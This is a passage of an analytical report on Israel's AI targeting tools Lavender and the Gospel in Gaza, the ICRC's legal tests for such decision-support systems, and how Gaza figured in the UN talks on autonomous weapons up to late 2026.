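The ICRC also wants lawyers to examine these systems before armies rely on them. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons and methods of warfare. In the ICRC's view, this includes software that is part of how an army uses a weapon, even if the software fires nothing. Reviewers would have to consider how people actually behave when using the software, including automation bias, and repeat the review if the army used it for a new purpose. Israel has not joined the protocol, so it could dispute that Article 36 binds it. The ICRC recommends reviewing other AI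 tools that inform decisions to use force or detain people, at least as good practice.

### Applying the ICRC's tests to Gaza

The ICRC has not published any such comparison. The one here is an outside reading of the ICRC's general text, and its result depends mostly on whose account of the practice is right.

If the officers' account is accurate, the 20-second check left the officer with only Lavender's score as evidence that the target was a militant, which looks very much like the rubber stamp the ICRC describes. The commander who later approved the strike might have known a good deal about the house and the people in it. But if everyone after the first officer treated the target's status as settled, none of them would have caught a misidentification.

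If the IDF's account is accurate, analysts independently verified each target and used Lavender as one source among several, which would satisfy the ICRC's demand for cross-checking. A legal review would still be needed, because even a "general-purpose database" is part of the targeting process if analysts use it to find people to attack.

An intelligence officer quoted by +972 and Common Dreams defended the shortcuts. "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target," he said. IHL takes time pressure into account, because it requires only precautions that are feasible. His argument is convincing when soldiers are under fire, but much weaker when the target is a junior militant asleep at home and time is short largely because the military decided to pursue tens of thousands of people at once.

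Two of the ICRC's more technical recommendations also apply closely to what the officers described. The ICRC wants developers to retest a system after any change that alters its effects. The officers described only one manual check, though the military sometimes lowered the score threshold and so changed who was on the list. The ICRC also warns that when several systems feed into one decision, an error in the first can spread through the rest. If Lavender wrongly marked a civilian, Where's Daddy? and the program that estimated civilian numbers could not have made that person a lawful target, however accurate they were.

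Where's Daddy? also illustrates the ICRC's more hopeful argument. The software signals when a man has come home, which means his family is probably with him. An army could perhaps use the same software to delay a strike until he leaves, but according to the officers, the air force used it to strike men at home.

### Why officials said so little

The officials' own words support some explanations for their reticence much better than others.

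Uncertainty about the facts is the best-supported explanation, at least at first. Washington had not verified the report in April 2024, and Human Rights Watch still could not document the tools' use that September. Uncertainty explains less as the months pass without a result from Washington. It also doesn't explain why Kirby didn't say whether 20 seconds of review would be acceptable, since he could have answered that without knowing whether anyone in Israel had done it.

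One government, Britain's, explicitly cited intelligence secrecy, in Rutley's December answer. But the policy he cited is general, so it doesn't show that Britain had any information about the Gospel or wanted to protect a particular exchange with Israel.

Alliance with Israel is a plausible motive, but the evidence for it is weaker. Kirby called Israel "an ally and a friend and a partner" at the 4 April briefing, but he was answering a question about American leverage, not AI. He also warned that day that American policy on Gaza would change if Israel did not do more to protect civilians and aid workers, so friendship with Israel did not rule out public criticism. Alliance also does not explain the Irish answer, because Ireland had no such alliance and recognised a Palestinian state the following month.

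Governments may also have hesitated to condemn a type of software that their own armed forces use or want. This is an inference from the ICRC's observation that many states already have such tools. None of the American, British or Irish officials gave it as a reason.

Some of the American silence was probably also due to reporters not following up much on their questions about AI. Kirby and Miller were taking dozens of questions in a week dominated by the deaths of aid workers, famine and hostage talks. A spokesman without a prepared answer will usually promise to check, and reporters have to keep asking to get a reply.

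The ICRC's reasons are the best documented, because it publicly describes its confidential method and its need for continuous contact with the authorities. Criticising a named Israeli system could endanger its work with hostages, detainees and people who need aid. These reasons explain its general practice well, but they don't show that the ICRC ever considered a public statement about Lavender and decided against one.

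## How Gaza entered the UN talks on autonomous weapons and military AI

Diplomats in Geneva had spent about a decade discussing weapons that choose their own targets when the reports on the Gospel and Lavender appeared. Palestine pressed the diplomats to deal with Gaza, and campaigners cited Gaza as a warning. But the talks were about autonomous weapons, and the two systems were not autonomous weapons as the Israeli officers described them.

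### What the Geneva talks cover

The talks take place in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all the treaty's members. In 2023 the members told the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group was to draft the contents of an agreement that might or might not be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, combined states' proposals into a draft known as the rolling text and revised it as the talks went on.

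Under the consensus rule, a single state can block any decision, even on procedure. At the CCW's annual meeting in November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if others accepted limits on what non-governmental organisations could do there. Several delegations refused, and the meeting lost most of its first day before going ahead informally, according to *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024). Varella writes for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

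The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system still counts if an officer sets its parameters in advance, as with a drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself in an area the officer has chosen. Lavender and the Gospel fall outside the definition because they only recommended targets.

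An earlier draft of the definition, from August 2024, came closer to covering what the officers described because it also included weapon systems that need "only nominal human input after activation". Some delegations wanted to keep this clause, arguing that without it a state could add a button for someone to press and take its weapon outside the rules. Others said the phrase was open to different interpretations and might fit better elsewhere in the text. The chair left it out of the version he circulated at the end of the session (in den Bosch, 2024, *Chair's summary*). Panama objected that most of the room had supported it (Varella, 2024, *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*).

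The clause might not have covered Lavender, although "nominal human input" is a good description of an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name and calls himself a stamp of approval. The clause applied to weapons that someone had already activated, while a name on Lavender's list still had to pass through several people before anyone dropped a bomb. In den Bosch's account of the disagreement doesn't connect the clause or its removal with Gaza.

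### Palestine's working paper

Palestine, a member of the CCW, made its case in writing at the November 2024 meeting. Its *Working Paper* (2024) complains that many governments, including some that claim to lead efforts on regulation, are "more comfortable speaking in theoretical terms" than discussing what Israel is doing. Palestine said it had repeatedly warned the GGE that armies would use AI to commit international crimes and would test it on people in the Global South.

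Its three main demands were a binding treaty, particularly to ban autonomous weapons designed to target people; an immediate moratorium on developing such weapons until states agreed on safeguards; and an arms embargo on Israel.

The complaint has some force. At the same meeting, 46 states jointly criticised Russia's conduct in Ukraine, so delegations were willing to name a country when they wanted to. (That criticism was about explosive weapons and attacks on cities, not AI.) But several of the paper's factual and legal claims are weaker than Palestine made them sound:

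| What Palestine wrote | How well it holds up |
|---|---|
| The Human Rights Council condemned Israel's use of AI in the commission of international crimes. | The Council condemned AI use that "may contribute to" such crimes, and that clause does not name Israel. |
| The 34th International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent confirmed the call to ban autonomous weapons that target people, in its second resolution. | The second resolution is about cyber and other digital operations in armed conflict, so it is poor authority for banning a type of weapon. |
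| The Gospel and Lavender are the "primary reason" for the large number of civilian deaths in Gaza. | Palestine gave no evidence for this. No outsider knows how many deaths resulted from the systems' recommendations. |
| Israel's autonomous weapons include remote-controlled quadcopters, according to the UN special rapporteur on racism. | A person flies a remote-controlled drone, so remote control is not evidence of autonomy. |

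Palestine implies that Lavender and the Gospel are autonomous weapons but never says so outright. It opens with the use of "AI, Autonomous Weapons Systems" against Palestinians, then gives the two systems as its main examples.

This made it easier for Israel to respond. Varella reported that Israel told the meeting it used no AI system that autonomously chose or attacked targets, and that people identified the targets. Like the IDF's earlier denials, this did not answer the officers' allegation of minimal checking. Palestine could have made that allegation central to its paper without calling any system autonomous.

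### Who else raised Gaza, and what came of it

Many other delegations spoke about Gaza at the meeting. The Arab Group, the Non-Aligned Movement and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation criticised Israel's attacks there and in Lebanon. The European Union, Germany, Luxembourg, Britain and the United States supported Israel's right to defend itself but expressed concern about the humanitarian situation. Varella's account, which is not exhaustive, does not record any of them mentioning the use of AI in Gaza.

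In March 2024, before the Lavender report, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) urged the GGE to make more use of evidence from real wars. It said that algorithms were already assisting targeting in Ukraine and Gaza, with varying degrees of human oversight.

That August, Stop Killer Robots (2024), a coalition of more than 250 organisations, told the group it was "horrified" by reports of Israel's use of AI systems in Gaza to suggest targets, with minimal human approval. It correctly called these decision support systems before discussing autonomous weapons separately. A campaign article from September 2025, *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, again cited decision support in Gaza as a reason for urgency and also mentioned weapons with "concerning levels of autonomy" there.

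It became riskier for campaigners to name countries. At the opening of the GGE's final session on 31 August 2026, Russia agreed to the rules of procedure on the understanding that non-governmental organisations would not politicise the work or accuse member states of anything. Russia said its agreement would be void if they did, according to a machine transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). A campaigner who criticised Israel by name could therefore have disrupted the session, though Russia had obvious reasons of its own for wanting this condition. In den Bosch also skipped general statements, which are the usual opportunity to raise a current war, because the group had only 30 hours of meeting time left.

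Israel's other recorded interventions dealt with law and definitions. In August 2024 it wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the definition of autonomous weapons so that the talks would not spread into fields such as law enforcement. In its written views for a UN report on autonomous weapons that year, Israel said these weapons could serve both military necessity and humanitarian considerations.

Israel made its argument most relevant to Lavender in March 2024, a few weeks before the investigation appeared. According to *Red Flags of Automating Violence* (Acheson 2024), Israel said it was impossible to define a level of human interaction below which a weapon would be unlawful in itself. Acheson took this to mean that Israel believes it can use weapons without any human control, but Israel's statement did not go that far. By Israel's reasoning, a 20-second check would not be unlawful just because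 it was short, though the duty to verify the target would still apply.

No available record attributes a change in the rolling text to Gaza. The December 2025 version doesn't mention Gaza or decision support. It asks states to prevent and mitigate automation bias, which is the ICRC's main worry about decision support, but the August 2024 draft already had a similar measure. In both versions, the measure applies only to autonomous weapons.

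The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week without mentioning Gaza. In the United Nations' transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria welcomed the agreement but said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

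### Whether the talks should cover decision support

People who want wider rules point to harm that is already happening. Stop Killer Robots told the GGE that it was concerned about every technology that erodes human decision-making over the use of force, and that states should prevent unacceptable practices across military AI. Narrower rules could also be evaded. If a treaty restricted drones that pick their own targets but did not cover a list of 37,000 names that officers approve in seconds, an army could avoid the restrictions by adding a token approval, and civilians would be in much the same danger as before.

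Delegations argued far more about definitions than about Lavender, so the case against widening the talks has to be inferred. The GGE's mandate is limited to lethal autonomous weapon systems, and Israel, China and India resisted wording that might extend the talks to other fields. "Decision support" is also such a broad category that a carelessly drafted rule could restrict both programs that score people for suspicion and maps that show a commander where the hospitals are.

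Existing law already requires an officer who approves a strike to verify the target, and an officer who ignores that duty might ignore a new treaty as well. Russia and some other states think existing law is enough even for autonomous weapons. Because the talks require consensus, adding a second disputed category would give reluctant states another reason to block agreement on autonomous weapons.

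Even the organisations most worried about decision-support systems did not ask the GGE to redefine them as autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots wanted action on them "alongside" rules for autonomous weapons. In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) asked states to keep the existing definition of autonomous weapons rather than narrow it.

The dropped clause on nominal human input looks like a sensible compromise. It would have discouraged the most perfunctory approvals without affecting hospital maps. States would still have had to agree on what "nominal" means, which depends heavily on the situation. For example, twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that an incoming object is a missile, but not that a person is a fighter.

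### The General Assembly's wider subject

The UN General Assembly could avoid two of these obstacles because it decides by vote, so one state cannot block it, and it can choose a broader subject. In December 2024 it adopted resolution 79/239, which asked Guterres to gather views on AI in the military domain, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. That focus fits Lavender and the Gospel well.

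The request did not require anyone to discuss Gaza, though. Guterres was to summarise the views he received, not investigate how any army used AI. The ICRC's submission of April 2025, for instance, named no Israeli system. After Guterres published his report that year, the Assembly arranged informal exchanges among states for 2026. Governments could discuss military AI there but had no mandate to negotiate rules for it.

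Palestine did name Gaza in a 2025 statement to the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. It said the world had witnessed "the horror" of AI's use in Gaza, and warned that AI-assisted systems can "accelerate targeting cycles, generate expansive target lists" and make misidentification more likely. The statement is much closer than the 2024 working paper to what the Israeli officers described, although Palestine still included autonomous weapons among the systems it meant.

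The UN General Assembly held consultations in 2025 under its separate series of resolutions on autonomous weapons. Ireland had welcomed these as a chance to discuss concerns beyond international humanitarian law. But they were still about autonomous weapons, so they did not fill the gap that Palestine had complained about.

### From Iran to the Security Council, March to November 2026

Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) was made on behalf of 39 CCW members and three observer states. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reported that these states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. They included Palestine, France and Germany, even though the text covered only autonomous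 weapons. By the end of the GGE's 2–6 March 2026 session, more than 70 states had taken this position.

That session took place during the American war on Iran, amid reports that the US military was using Anthropic's AI model Claude. The American delegation refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) presents the use of AI for targeting as context for this refusal. This may partly explain it, but the United States had already opposed stricter wording in August 2024, when it objected to requiring that the effects of autonomous weapons be predictable and traceable. The article mentions Gaza once, together with Iran, as a place where people were already being harmed by AI. It does not report that any government raised Gaza or decision support during the session.

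Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed their joint appeal for a treaty on autonomous weapons in August 2026. They first made the appeal on 5 October 2023, two days before the Hamas-led attack on Israel, so the war in Gaza cannot have prompted it. The original appeal called for negotiations to conclude by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. Austria cited the renewed appeal in September when it argued for a negotiating mandate, but did not mention Gaza or decision support.

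The CCW's members met on 16 November to decide what to do with the GGE's report. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A clear majority had initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

The talks ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November, and the majority made one concession after another to win over Russia and the United States. The proposed "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Russia still reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text by 3:30 a.m., according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".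 Experts have two years to draft it, and its legal force is undecided.

Løvold attributes the weak result to Russian and American objections and doesn't mention Gaza. Decision support came up only in an outside reaction, from Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, who warned that armies were already using "AI in the targeting cycle". The instrument is meant to deal with autonomous weapons.

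Three days later, the Security Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Guterres told the Council that today's wars had become testing grounds for AI-enabled targeting, and that algorithms were reportedly shaping more and more life-and-death decisions, from intelligence gathering to target selection. He also warned against letting AI become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability", Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. His remarks plainly cover decision support and resemble what he said about Gaza in April 2024, but Xinhua's account does not mention Gaza.

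India also spoke only in general terms, calling for human oversight of AI in armed conflict, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026). Guterres again urged states to start negotiating a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons.
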